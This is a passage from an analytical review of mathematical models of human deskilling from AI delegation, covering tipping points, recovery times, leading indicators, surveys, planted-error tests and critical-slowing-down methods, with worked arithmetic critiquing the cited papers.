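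In the equations, the high-skill state remains stable until *K* reaches 1. Park and colleagues attribute the lower threshold in the simulation to random variation, which can push people from one state towards the other. But the starting point also matters, because the simulated people began with about 80% capability and 10% delegation, and from there the equations lead to full delegation at *K* = 0.85 even without randomness. A population that started with more skill and delegated less could withstand a better AI, so 0.85 is not a fixed limit on how capable AI can safely become.

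The value of *K* for any real job is also unclear. Park and colleagues estimate it by dividing AI scores on four benchmarks by human scores, which gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. Taken literally, these figures mean that AI passed the threshold more than three years ago, yet it still assists only a small share of work hours in the United States. This does not refute the model, because exam questions are a poor measure of performance in whole jobs and the researchers treat their estimates as upper bounds.

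The simulations also suggest that forced practice helps. With *K* at 0.90, people ended with a capability of 0.13 if the AI never failed and 0.35 if it failed a quarter of the time. In a separate set of simulations, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raised their final capability from 0.16 to 0.31. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but 0.31 is still less than a third of full competence. Even with a 40% requirement, people ended at only 0.53.

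### How long recovery takes once people stop delegating

Park and colleagues consider full dependence irreversible in practice. They estimate that people with no capability left would need about 2,000 time units to regain half, and write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover, but their equation gives a much shorter recovery time.

If people stop delegating, *D* is zero and capability grows at the rate *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*). The time needed to get from zero to one half is then

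*t* = ln((1 + 2*ε*)/*ε*) / (*α*(1 + *ε*)) ≈ ln(1/*ε*) / *α*

When *ε* is 0.01, this is about 4.6/*α*, or 92 time units at the baseline learning speed. The figure of 2,000 is 1/(*αε*), which assumes that people keep learning as slowly as they do at the start. In the model, they learn faster as their capability returns, and at a capability of 0.1 they learn about ten times as fast as at zero. A sensitivity test elsewhere in the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 time units for the same *ε*, which also contradicts the figure of 2,000.

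Recovery is not much slower than the decline. At the baseline forgetting speed, people who delegate everything take about 92 time units (ln(0.8/0.05)/0.03) to fall from 80% capability to 5%.

What keeps people dependent in this model is that they go on delegating. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, prove this for a similar model. If people always delegate the same share of tasks, *p*, their skill settles at

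(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + *Δp*)

wherever it started, with *Δ* setting how strongly they forget. When *Δ* is 2, people who delegate half their tasks settle at 33% of full skill. If they cut that to 10%, they recover to 82%. Two different outcomes become possible only when people adjust how much they delegate by comparing their own results with the AI's.

In the model of Park and colleagues, a ban, a long outage or a firm rule against delegating would therefore lead to recovery. Recovery might still come too late, since it takes 92 time units, or 21 months if each unit is a week. But any skill that takes 21 months to relearn would cause the same problem, even without a tipping point.

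### Fitting the model to real declines

To estimate how fast people forget, Park and colleagues take a percentage decline from each of four studies and calculate

*β* = −ln(1 − decline) / time

For instance, adenoma detection among the Polish doctors fell by 21% in relative terms over about 12 weeks, which gives a rate of loss of 0.02 a week. The method requires a measured percentage loss of skill, which the studies of navigation and flying did not provide.

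For navigation, the researchers convert a correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and spatial memory into a decline of about 30% over three years. A correlation measures how consistently two things vary together, not the size of the change. The correlation could be the same whether heavy GPS users had lost 2% of their spatial memory and light users 1%, or heavy users had lost 40% and light users 20%.

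For flying, they treat a 38% failure rate as a 38% loss of capability. But if the pass mark on a test is 70 and pilots' average score slips from 80 to 72, many more pilots would fail even though the average fell by only 10%. For mathematics, they use the 17% gap between the Turkish students who had GPT Base and their classmates, which reflects less learning, not necessarily lost skill.

In each case the researchers adjust one unknown number to match one observed decline. The model could have matched almost any decline this way, so the match is no evidence that the model is right. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a larger test based on PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. They use 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and treat the share of people using the internet as the rate of delegation. With three adjustable numbers, the model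 accounts for 94.6% of the variation in scores.

That is less impressive than it sounds. Much of the variation comes from lasting differences between countries such as Finland and Indonesia, which a model can match by starting each country at its own first score. Internet use is also a very rough measure of how much pupils rely on machines for mathematics, and scores may have fallen because of the pandemic or changes in what schools taught. The data end before the release of ChatGPT. Most importantly, the average score across developed countries fell only from 500 to 472, so the data include no collapse or recovery that could test the idea of a tipping point.

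Park and colleagues say that current evidence supports their decay rates but not the existence of a threshold, which they call a "model-derived hypothesis". They overstate the support for the decay rates, given how they obtained those for navigation and flying.

### Spending the saved time on another skill

People who delegate one task may use the time to get better at another, so a model of a single skill could overestimate the overall loss. Park and colleagues test this by adding a second skill and giving people a fixed amount of time to divide between the two.

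If AI can do only the first task and people waste the time it saves, they lose the first skill and keep the second. If they instead spend all that time practising the second skill, their average capability ends slightly higher than it would have been without AI. But if AI becomes good at both tasks, they lose both skills however they divide their time. Park and colleagues conclude that moving effort elsewhere only delays the collapse.

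That conclusion holds only if there is no third skill to practise. A translator whose AI handles contracts and novels might spend more time advising clients or checking the AI's work, but the model includes neither. The model does show that the benefit depends on how people use the time they save, which their employers could record.

### When a weak capacity is harder to rebuild

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, describes a different kind of trap, in which skill can keep falling after the AI has gone. The model concerns adaptive capacity, *z*, which is the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. People maintain it by exploring, for example by diagnosing a fault themselves or trying several solutions. If *s* is the amount of exploration, on a scale from 0 to 1, capacity changes at the rate

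d*z*/d*t* = *ηsz*ᵞ(1 − *z*) − *ρ*(1 − *s*)*z*

The first term is rebuilding and the second is loss. AI reduces exploration according to

*s* = *s*₀ − *αa*

where *a* is the intensity of AI use, *s*₀ is the amount of exploration without AI, and *α* now stands for how much exploration AI displaces.

The important assumption is that *γ* is greater than 1, which gives rebuilding increasing returns. Battu argues that an organisation with mentors, good routines and experienced staff gets more out of each hour of exploration than one that has lost them. If *γ* is 2, halving a small capacity cuts rebuilding to about a quarter but only halves the loss. Below some level, capacity therefore disappears faster than people can rebuild it.

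In Battu's main example, *η* is 4, *ρ* is 1, *γ* is 2, *s*₀ is 0.85 and *α* is 0.6. Capacity holds steady when rebuilding equals loss, which happens when

*z*(1 − *z*) = (1 − *s*) / 4*s*

The left side can never exceed one quarter, so capacity has no steady level above zero once *s* falls below 0.5. Exploration falls that low when the intensity of AI use, *a*, exceeds (0.85 − 0.5)/0.6, or about 0.583. At lower intensities there are two solutions. The higher is a stable level of capacity, and the lower is the point below which capacity falls towards zero.

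| Intensity of AI use | Exploration | Stable high level of capacity | Level below which capacity collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.583 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Above 0.583 | Below 0.50 | None | Any level |

An organisation that passes 0.583 still recovers if it stops using AI before its capacity falls below about 0.05, because the first row of the table then applies again. Suppose a time unit is a year, so an organisation that never explored would lose 63% of its capacity in a year. An organisation starting at 0.95 would then take about five years to fall below 0.05 if it used AI at full intensity, and about 16 years at an intensity of 0.65.

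Recovery could become too slow well before that point. The equation implies that, with AI removed, capacity takes 1.2 years to return to 0.9 from 0.5, two years from 0.3, and 5.7 years from 0.1. For an organisation that could wait only two years, a fall below about 0.3 would therefore be irreversible in practice, even though capacity would eventually recover from a much lower level.

Battu chose these numbers as illustrations and did not fit them to data. The trap also requires *γ* to be greater than 1. Battu notes that recovery is smooth when *γ* is below 1, and the threshold also disappears when *γ* is exactly 1. Studies of individual relearning show little sign of increasing returns, since people often regain a faded skill quickly. A profession in which each expert trains two newcomers grows in proportion to its number of experts, which corresponds to a *γ* of about 1. Increasing returns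 are more plausible for an institution that needs teachers, suppliers and equipment at the same time, as Britain's submarine builders did.

An organisation that has fallen into the trap can get out by doing more than removing the AI. It could, for example, increase exploration through apprenticeships or protected time for practice. In the same example, raising exploration from 0.85 to 0.95 lowers the point of collapse from about 0.05 to 0.013. Using AI could even increase exploration and build capacity if the system asked users for their own diagnosis before giving an answer.

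The loss may also be hard to notice while the work stays the same. Battu models a switch to a new way of working as crossing a barrier, and the chance of crossing it falls exponentially as capacity shrinks. With a moderate barrier, a fall in capacity from 0.9 to 0.3 could make a successful switch about nine times less likely, even if staff still handled familiar cases as well as before.

### When people copy whoever is doing better

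Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models people who decide whether to use AI by watching each other. The work of someone who does not use AI is worth their own skill, *s*, which is 1 for an expert. Work done with AI is worth *b*, whoever does it. Skill changes at the rate

d*s*/d*t* = *r*(1 − *s*) without AI, or −*ks* with AI

so *r* is the speed of relearning and *k* is the speed of erosion.

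From time to time, each person looks at someone else at random. If the other person works in the opposite way, they copy that person with probability

0.5 + 0.4 × (the value of the other person's work − the value of their own)

People who copy someone else can see how well that person is doing, but not how well they would do themselves. An AI user who copies a successful expert has to work with whatever skill she has left.

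A population of experts adopts AI only if *b* is greater than 1, because otherwise AI users do worse than the people around them. Going back is harder because the first person to give up AI in a population that has lost its skill starts with almost no skill herself, so her work is poor and few people copy her. She improves with practice, but she may return to AI before she has improved much. Lambiotte shows that independent work spreads only if the average skill of people who give up AI, over the time they work without it, exceeds *b*.

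With the default speeds, that happens when *b* is below 0.32. So if AI-assisted work is worth 0.6, a population of experts continues to work without AI, while a population that already depends on AI keeps using it, even though everyone would eventually do better work without it. In simulations that placed 20 people without AI among 10,000 AI users, the chance of a general return disappeared when *b* was between 0.30 and 0.34, close to the calculated threshold.

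Doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold for return from 0.32 to 0.49, so a population can give up AI even when AI is more useful. The speed of erosion affects neither threshold, because experts who have never used AI have lost no skill, and once everyone has relied on it for long enough, their skill is gone.

The faster skills erode, the sooner a temporary advantage for AI becomes permanent. Lambiotte simulated a period of cheap or unusually good AI by raising *b* from 0.6 to 1.2 and later lowering it. People occasionally switched at random, so someone was always trying the alternative. Assuming people reconsider their choice about once a week, none of the simulated populations stayed dependent after a 15-week boost, and all of them did after 17 weeks. Halving the speed of erosion raised the critical length of the boost from 16 weeks to 21, and doubling the speed lowered it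 to 13.

Those simulations assume that skill fades and returns over about five weeks, much faster than most studies of skill decay suggest. In the largest meta-analysis, gains in accuracy halved in about six and a half months. If skill fades at that rate, Lambiotte's formula, extended slightly beyond the speeds used in the simulations, gives a critical period of about 66 weeks. This figure is rough because it leaves the speed of relearning unchanged, but it suggests that a few months of cheap AI would usually be too short to lock people in.

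Other features of AI could weaken or remove the trap. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, independently developed a similar model in which AI-assisted work loses value as more people use AI, because their work becomes too alike. In this model, the population had two stable states only if the effect of lost skill outweighed this loss of originality. Lambiotte found that the range of *b* with two stable states shrank from 0.24 to 0.05 when AI users' results depended substantially on their own skill.

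Imitation describes freelancers or students better than staff in hospitals and tax offices, where managers decide which tools people use. If a manager in Lambiotte's model told everyone to stop using AI, people would regain half their lost skill in three or four weeks at the model's default speed. In this model, as in that of Park and colleagues, people remain dependent because they keep choosing AI, and they recover if they have to practise.

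### Why average skill can mislead

In Lambiotte's model, two populations with the same average skill and the same number of AI users can have opposite outcomes. Suppose AI-assisted work is worth 0.6 and there are two towns where 70% of people use AI. In each town, 60% of people are fully skilled and the other 40% have no skill.

| Per 1,000 people | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled people among the 300 who do not use AI | 300 | 120 |
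| Skilled people among the 700 who use AI | 300 | 480 |
| Long-run outcome | Everyone works without AI | Everyone uses AI |

People in the first town who look at someone working without AI see excellent results, so they are likely to work without it too. In the second town, people who look at someone working without AI mostly see poor results, even though the town has just as many skilled people. Most of those people are using AI, so others cannot see what they could do without it, and their skill fades until they go back to working without it.

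With these settings, ten more skilled people among those who do not use AI help a population return about as much as 29 more among those who do. Lambiotte obtained this ratio of roughly three to one from the boundary between simulated populations that returned and those that did not. The ratio depends on how fast skill erodes. It is about 2.5 when skill erodes half as fast and about five when it erodes twice as fast.

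Average skill correctly predicted the outcome in 86% of the simulations that started with 70% of people using AI. A calculation that used each group's average skill and the spread of skill among people not using AI was right in 97% of them. The spread matters because the least skilled people take up AI first, which raises the average skill of those not yet using it.

Frigerio and colleagues found that modelling only average skill can also exaggerate the risk of a trap. When they treated everyone as having average skill, the population adopted AI once its benefit reached 0.925 and gave it up only when the benefit fell to 0.325. When they tracked each person's skill, with skills adapting quickly, the two tipping points were much closer, at 0.96 and 0.79. People who kept working without AI stayed skilled, so others had better examples to follow. The drawback was that the population split into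 highly skilled people and people with hardly any skill.

### What researchers would need to measure

The models attribute dependence to different causes, so testing them requires different data.

| Model | What to measure | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Unaided performance, the share of tasks people delegate, and how well AI does the same tasks | People do not delegate more as they fall further behind the AI |
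| Battu | Exploration, unaided performance on unfamiliar problems, and how fast groups rebuild from different levels | Weak groups rebuild at least as fast as strong ones, relative to what they have left |
| Lambiotte | Unaided performance of users and non-users separately, how often people switch, and the speeds of erosion and relearning | People's decisions to use AI do not depend on how well others are doing |

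Measuring unaided performance only on tasks that people choose to do alone is unreliable, because people may keep the easy ones and delegate the rest. Huang and Vishnoi suggest giving people randomly chosen tasks to do without AI. This would work best if people could not refuse, as some of METR's developers did.

The most obvious gap is relearning speed, which the withdrawal experiments described earlier mostly did not measure. It appears in all three models, and in Lambiotte's it determines whether a population can return.

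### Predictions that differ from gradual decline

Suppose instead that there are no tipping points, and unaided skill drifts towards a level set by how much people currently practise. People who had relied on AI would still do worse when they lost it, even if their assisted performance had improved. Those who practised regularly would keep more skill, and recovery might take months. None of these findings would therefore be evidence of a tipping point.

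One distinctive prediction of tipping-point models is that a small improvement in AI, or a small cut in its price, could cause a large fall in unaided skill, and that undoing the change would not bring the skill back. A sudden fall alone would be weak evidence, because a firm might have changed its policy that month. A failure to recover after conditions returned to normal would be stronger evidence, provided researchers allowed enough time for ordinary relearning.

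In Battu's model, past AI use should also have lasting effects on skill. Under gradual decline, two groups that now use AI equally should eventually reach the same level of skill, whatever they did before. Battu proposes testing this by randomly assigning groups to reach the same level of AI use by different routes. For example, one group of claims assessors could use AI for a fifth of their cases throughout, while another used it for almost all of their cases for a year and then cut back to a fifth. If the second group caught up, gradual decline would be enough to explain the results. If it stayed behind or got worse despite the extra practice, that would support Battu's model.

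This experiment could miss the trap in the other two models, because it would make the assessors cut back on AI, which leads to recovery in those models. To test for the trap, researchers would need to let both groups choose how much AI to use after the first year. The models by Lambiotte and by Park and colleagues predict that the heavy users would keep using AI more than the other group if they had lost enough skill, even with the same tools at the same price. People also stick with familiar software out of habit, so researchers would need to retrain a random half of the heavy users and see whether regaining the skill led them to use AI less.

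## Which signs would come first

The best-known possible early sign of skill loss from AI is the fall in unaided detection among the Polish colonoscopy doctors. Margondai and colleagues describe it as a contested first signal, partly because an earlier randomised trial found that the same kind of AI did not improve detection. Even if the fall was real, something else probably changed before it, such as how much the doctors practised unaided or how carefully they looked. A hospital that wants time to act has to watch for those earlier changes. It also has to find out whether any loss can still be reversed, which a detection rate does not show.

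### What makes a good leading indicator

A good leading indicator moves early, tracks the outcome, costs little to measure and is hard to game.

The warning has to leave enough time to confirm the change, approve a response and rebuild the skill. Suppose an insurer needs a year of readings to be confident that a measure has changed, six months to approve a budget and two years to retrain its staff. The measure then has to start moving at least three and a half years before the insurer's capacity falls below what it needs.

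A measure that tracks the outcome has to avoid false alarms as well as missed warnings. When few offices are in danger, even a fairly accurate measure gives mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of an agency's 200 offices are heading for an irreversible loss. A measure that flags eight of those ten, and wrongly flags a tenth of the other 190, produces 27 alarms, of which 19 are false.

Detecting a trend takes repeated measurements, so it matters how easy each sign is to measure. Logging how often staff switch off the AI costs an employer almost nothing, but giving every doctor a yearly exam without AI takes them away from patients.

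People game a measure when their pay or reputation depends on it. A manager whose bonus depends on the results of an outage drill can hold it on a quiet day with the most experienced staff. Picking the day at random makes this harder.

### The order in which eight measures would probably move

The table lists eight possible signs in the order they would probably appear at an institution whose experienced staff gradually hand a task to AI. The order is an inference from how skills fade and institutions lose capacity. No study has validated it, because nobody has followed a workplace from its first use of AI to an irreversible loss. The lead times are rough guesses at how long before the loss becomes irreversible each measure would start to change.

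| Measure | Likely lead time | Existing data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of unaided practice | Many years | Surveys and logs of AI use; pilots' recent landings | People may work faster, or practise only on easy cases |
| Refusal to work without AI | Several years | METR's trouble recruiting developers | People may find unaided work slow but still be able to do it |
| Unaided performance on unfamiliar cases | Several years | Flight simulators and short AI experiments | A poor start may reflect surprise; some cases are harder than others |
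| Detection of planted errors | Several years | Experiments with coding agents | Inattention looks like lost skill; people learn to expect the errors |
| Relearning time | One year to several | Army and laboratory studies; almost nothing on AI users | The test may have better teachers than a real retraining programme |
| Number of people able to teach | Years, if staff ages show who will retire | Staff records; surgeons' case logs | The count may include experts who are out of practice |
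| Fallback capacity | Months to a few years | Outages, cyberattacks and drills | A short drill does not show how long staff could keep going |
| Removal of manual procedures and equipment | Little or none | Purchasing and disposal records | Manuals can stay on the shelf after nobody can follow them |

A decline in unaided practice would come first, because skill fades through disuse. Refusal to work without AI would come next, because people can find unaided work tedious long before they become bad at it, as some of METR's developers seem to have done. Performance on unfamiliar cases should fall before performance on routine ones, which people can often handle from habit. Relearning time would probably rise more slowly, mainly as people who never had the skill replace those who did. The supply of teachers would shrink as experienced staff retire, and an institution would have little reason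 to keep its paper forms once nobody could use them.

Events could easily happen in a different order. An office that cuts its staff when it buys AI loses fallback capacity at once, even if nobody's skill has faded. A manager could also throw out the manual equipment on the first day, so its removal can be an early warning as well as the last step.

The order also fits deskilling better than never-skilling. Tsim and colleagues consider deskilling the most visible kind of failure because earlier assessments had shown that the person was competent. Newcomers have no such record, so in a workplace with high turnover, the number of people able to teach could shrink before anyone's score fell.

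### Surveys of workers and executives

None of the eight measures relies on people's opinions of their own skill or on their managers' opinions of it. Surveys of these opinions are cheap and common, but they are a poor substitute for testing the skill itself.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. The three waves had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and the share who used AI daily rose from 52% in the first to 96% in the last. Participants also tried four mathematics problems, with ChatGPT if they wanted it. 95% solved the easiest, a simple percentage, and 48% solved the hardest, which asked for the best solution within several constraints. The share who thought they had solved the hardest problem was about 35 percentage points higher than the share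 who had.

That gap suggests that people can be badly overconfident about difficult work done with AI. It is not evidence of skill loss, because nobody tested them without AI and accuracy fell from one problem to the next as the problems got harder. The gap is also uncertain because the researchers asked only ChatGPT users how confident they were, whereas the accuracy figures seem to cover everyone who answered. Hümmer and colleagues call the work a pilot. They had no comparison group, ran no tests of statistical significance and recruited whoever was available, so different people took part in different waves.

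Many more clinicians say they worry about deskilling. In Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, a report on a 2026 survey, 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses were concerned about it. Yet 73% of clinicians were somewhat or very confident that they could tell whether an AI answer was clinically valid without checking an outside source. A doctor could hold both views if she feared for her profession but trusted her own judgement. The survey did not test whether the clinicians' confidence was justified.

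The level of concern in surveys also depends heavily on the question asked. The Wolters Kluwer report defined deskilling as an overreliance on AI that reduces skill and the ability to spot poor recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*, so someone worried only about overreliance might have counted as worried about deskilling. Another 2026 survey, reported by Diagnostic Imaging, found that 39% of respondents were concerned about over-reliance and the resulting loss of skill. In a third, described in EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern*, 88% of doctors were at least mildly apprehensive. Wolters Kluwer also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells UpToDate, a reference work that clinicians use to check AI answers.

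The clinicians' fears and the Polish colonoscopy result don't confirm each other, although Scientific American reported them together and suggested that the fears might be justified. The survey covered American health workers using all kinds of AI, while the detection rates came from 19 Polish specialists using one kind. Asking the same survey question every year would show whether worry was growing, but news stories about deskilling could make it grow even if nobody's skill had changed.

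Executives are further from the work. *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills* (Goel, Martin and Kaffe, 2026) reports a survey of 70 senior leaders by Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on such problems. Half said they already saw deskilling in their organisations, but only one in ten companies had a company-wide strategy or targeted programmes to deal with it. Executives mostly see finished work, so it is unclear what those leaders had observed. In a larger survey by the consultancy Horváth, 74% of executives in 200 companies agreed that AI makes employees unlearn independent thinking and trust its answers uncritically, according to osna.fm's *Will AI Skills Erosion Force Businesses to Retrain Workforces?*. That statement combines two claims, so an executive who had noticed only the uncritical trust might still have agreed.

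The leaders' reports about training are more useful. In the BCG survey, 53% mentioned slower development of junior staff and 33% mentioned a decline in mentoring, coaching and knowledge sharing. Managers can see whether mentoring still takes place, and mentoring affects how many people will be able to teach in ten years.

### Why people misjudge their own skill

People judge their ability partly by their results, and AI changes the results. The bookkeeper in the first section catches more mistakes with her AI checker than she used to, so she can't tell that she now finds fewer by herself.

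People can also underestimate their own skill. If the checker fails and she struggles for an hour, she may conclude that she has forgotten her job when she only needs to get used to working without the checker. People's sense of their own skill could be wrong in either direction, and it is least reliable for those who never work unaided. The Turkish students and the Montreal drivers described earlier also misjudged themselves.

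Survey questions about behaviour avoid some of this. An employee may not know how well she could write a contract without AI, but she probably remembers whether she has done so this year. Her answer gives her employer a rough measure of unaided practice, the first indicator in the table.

### Tests with planted errors

Many people who use AI at work will have to catch its mistakes, so Mitchell and colleagues argue for measuring whether long use erodes that ability. Real mistakes are a poor test, because a good AI system makes few of them and nobody knows how many the reviewer missed. If one draft in 100 contains an error, a reviewer has to read about 1,000 drafts to come across ten. A tester who plants ten errors in 100 drafts knows where they are and can remove any that the reviewer misses before they do harm.

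*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, in which people supervised an AI agent that wrote code. The researchers planted defects that caused no visible failure. In one task, the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Of 71 attempts at tasks with such a defect, 35 produced evidence that could have revealed it, but even then people did not always deal with the defect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises what is probably the same experiment, with 36 participants who were confident while missing defects because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault.

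The experiment shows that people can miss errors, but not that using AI made them worse at finding them. To measure a decline, an employer would have to repeat the test over months or years with errors of similar difficulty. But people get used to the test, which could hide a decline. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* supervised the agent better in the second round than in the first.

The tester also has to count false alarms, because a reviewer who flags all 100 drafts catches every error without any skill. The planted errors should resemble those the AI makes, since someone who spots a misspelled name may still miss a plausible but invented court case.

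A low score could mean that reviewers have stopped paying attention or that they no longer know enough to recognise a mistake. To find out which, an organisation could return some of the drafts they approved and say that each contains an error. Reviewers who then find it quickly were probably not looking before, and better working habits might be enough to help them. Those who still cannot find it probably need retraining. Hümmer and colleagues recommend testing people on deliberately wrong AI answers, and Goel and colleagues report that some organisations already use false or unexpected AI output in training exercises. These "AI failure drills" could also serve as a measurement if someone recorded the scores.

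### The case for relearning time and teachers over test scores

Scores on tests taken without AI measure how much people can do now. The time people take to relearn a skill and the number of people able to teach it are probably better indicators of whether its loss is reversible.

Skill loss is practically irreversible when rebuilding the skill would take more time or money than the institution can bear. A test score measures neither, so it can help only by indicating how long rebuilding would take.

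The next premise is that rebuilding time depends mainly on how long each person needs to retrain and how many people can teach. This is true when the main constraint is a shortage of skilled people, but not when an institution lacks data, equipment or legal authority, as several described earlier did.

The last premise is that people's current scores do not determine either of those quantities. Two people with the same score, like the tax clerks described earlier, can need very different amounts of retraining. A score also cannot be used to tell whether anyone is left to teach the skill.

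Suppose two departments each have 60 staff. In the first, the average unaided score is 50 out of 100, everyone once had the skill, and retraining takes two weeks. Six people can each teach a group of five, so retraining everyone takes two rounds, or four weeks. In the second, the average is 65, but most staff learned the job with AI, and training takes eight weeks. Only one person can teach, also in groups of five, so training everyone takes 12 rounds, or 96 weeks. If each department can wait at most six months, the loss is irreversible only in the second, even though its score is higher.

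If the premises hold, relearning time and the number of teachers are better measures of reversibility than scores are, but there are several objections.

1. **Scores and relearning time usually move together.** Someone who has forgotten more generally has more to relearn. Among people with the same training, a falling score may be a good enough guide and is much cheaper to obtain. The link weakens as people who never had the skill join the workforce.

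2. **Relearning does not help in an emergency.** For work that cannot wait, unaided scores and fallback capacity are the right measures, so the argument applies only where there is time to retrain.

3. **Relearning time is hard to measure.** An employer has to take people off their jobs and retrain them, after which they no longer represent everyone else. It could retrain a small random sample, such as 10 of 120 clerks, and use a different sample next time. With only ten people, though, one very slow learner could change the average considerably.

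4. **A count of teachers can be wrong.** Some experts teach badly, and a retired employee who could return may not appear in the count. AI tutors might also allow each expert to train more people. The number is most informative when it gets close to zero, because losing the last teacher matters much more than losing one of 50.

5. **Scores may fall first.** An employer that watched only relearning time and teachers could miss the early part of a decline. It therefore needs both, with practice and scores as the early warning and the other two to judge how urgent the problem is.

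The argument also rests only on a definition and some arithmetic. Nobody has checked whether relearning time predicted which institutions later failed to recover. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a theoretical model, suggests how an employer could start collecting the data. Workers would do some tasks without AI, and the employer would measure their skill repeatedly, because a single score can't show how fast skill fades after heavy reliance or how fast it grows with hands-on work.

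### Critical slowing down

If skill loss has a tipping point, as some of the models predict, it may be possible to detect its approach without knowing where it is. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) popularised a method based on critical slowing down. Close to many tipping points, a system recovers more and more slowly from small shocks. Its readings then fluctuate more widely, and each one is more similar to the last.

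Suppose a profession tests a sample of its members without AI every year, and the average score is normally 80. A wave of retirements lowers it to 76. If the recovery rate is 0.5 a year, the four-point gap shrinks to 2.4 points after one year. If the rate has fallen to 0.05 a year, the same recovery takes ten years.

When shocks keep arriving at random, the correlation between one reading's distance from normal and the next's is

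correlation = exp(−*λ* × *Δt*)

where *λ* is the recovery rate and *Δt* is the time between readings. With yearly readings, a fall in the recovery rate from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the correlation from 0.61 to 0.95. If the yearly shocks stay the same size, the variance of the readings, a measure of how widely they fluctuate, becomes about 6.6 times as large.

This would be a large change, but the profession would need decades of data to detect it. With ten yearly readings, an estimated correlation of 0.61 has a standard error of about 0.25, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.1 to 1. With 20 readings the standard error is still about 0.18, and the profession would need 20 years of readings before the change and another 20 after it. Short records also tend to make high correlations look lower than they are.

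Testing people every month would help little, because researchers have to observe several recoveries to estimate how fast they happen, and at a recovery rate of 0.05 per year, half of a shock remains after 14 years. The method is more promising for skills that recover within days or weeks, because a year of frequent testing could cover many recoveries. *Measuring tropical rainforest resilience under non-Gaussian disturbances* (2023) reports simulations in which the method detected 99% of transitions when the data captured rapid changes. It also raised few false alarms once the researchers had filtered the data.

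### False alarms and missed warnings

The strongest evidence for critical slowing down comes from experiments in which researchers push a system towards a tipping point. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes one in which researchers gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

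The method has done much worse when nobody knows in advance whether a collapse is coming. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured how often the method raises false alarms. They used data from a simulated population, a laboratory population of water fleas and an Antarctic ice core, and for each they simulated 500 stable systems and 500 approaching a tipping point. When they looked for rising variance, they could catch 90% of the systems approaching a tipping point only by accepting false alarms from 49%, 81% and 93% of the stable ones, respectively. Even at the lowest of these rates, the method would be useless to the agency with 200 offices, because it would correctly flag nine of the ten offices in danger but also flag 93 that were not.

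Fitting an explicit model of a tipping point to the data cut the false alarm rate to 35% for the water fleas and to zero for the ice core, which had the most readings. But it raised the rate slightly for the simulated population, to 55%.

Looking back at past collapses can make the signals seem more reliable than they are. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated populations that nothing was pushing towards a tipping point. Some collapsed by chance, and those were more likely than the rest to show rising variance or correlation beforehand. A population that collapses by chance has usually drifted a long way from normal first, and that drift looks like slower recovery from disturbances.

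A researcher who studied only firms that had lost a skill could make the same mistake. Those firms' records might be full of apparent warnings that would not have helped anyone predict the loss. To avoid this, the researcher would have to include similar firms that kept the skill, or run an experiment with several groups.

Other studies have found the signals unreliable in practice. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) reports that they are often inaccurate on real data. Scheffer and colleagues had cited rising variance before epileptic seizures as a promising example, but a 2019 paper is titled *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*.

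*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) compared the method with a much simpler one, using temperature records from ten honeybee hives. Five had a mite infestation and eventually collapsed, while the other five survived. The researchers scored each signal by how well it separated the two groups, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. With readings taken every 20 minutes, correlation scored 0.38, variance 0.53, and a fall in the average temperature 0.66. Ten hives are too few to give precise scores, but in simulations, a year of data produced no lasting, statistically significant signal however often the researchers took readings, and a useful signal took more than four years to appear.

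An employer should therefore check whether average unaided performance is falling before it analyses how the scores fluctuate. Checking for critical slowing down would also miss some important losses. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) points out that some sudden shifts happen without critical slowing down, and that it can occur without a sudden shift. If a hospital closed its manual laboratory overnight, for example, the method would have no gradual approach to a tipping point to detect.

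### Measuring recovery by withdrawing the AI

Scheffer and colleagues also describe a more direct test, which is to disturb the system slightly and time its recovery. They consider this impractical for most natural systems, but an employer can switch off a team's AI for a few weeks and measure how well the team works without it as people get back into practice.

Suppose a team starts 20 points below its old unaided standard and halves the gap every week. After four weeks it is about one point short. Two years later, a similar team also starts 20 points down but takes three weeks to halve the gap, so after four weeks it is still about eight points short. Both teams had the same score on the first day, so only the speed of recovery shows that the skill has become harder to regain. The employer learns this from two four-week tests instead of decades of yearly readings.

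A slower recovery would not prove that a tipping point was near, because the second team might include more people who had never learned the skill, or might have had harder cases. But whatever the cause, an institution planning a return to unaided work needs to know that rebuilding the skill would take longer.

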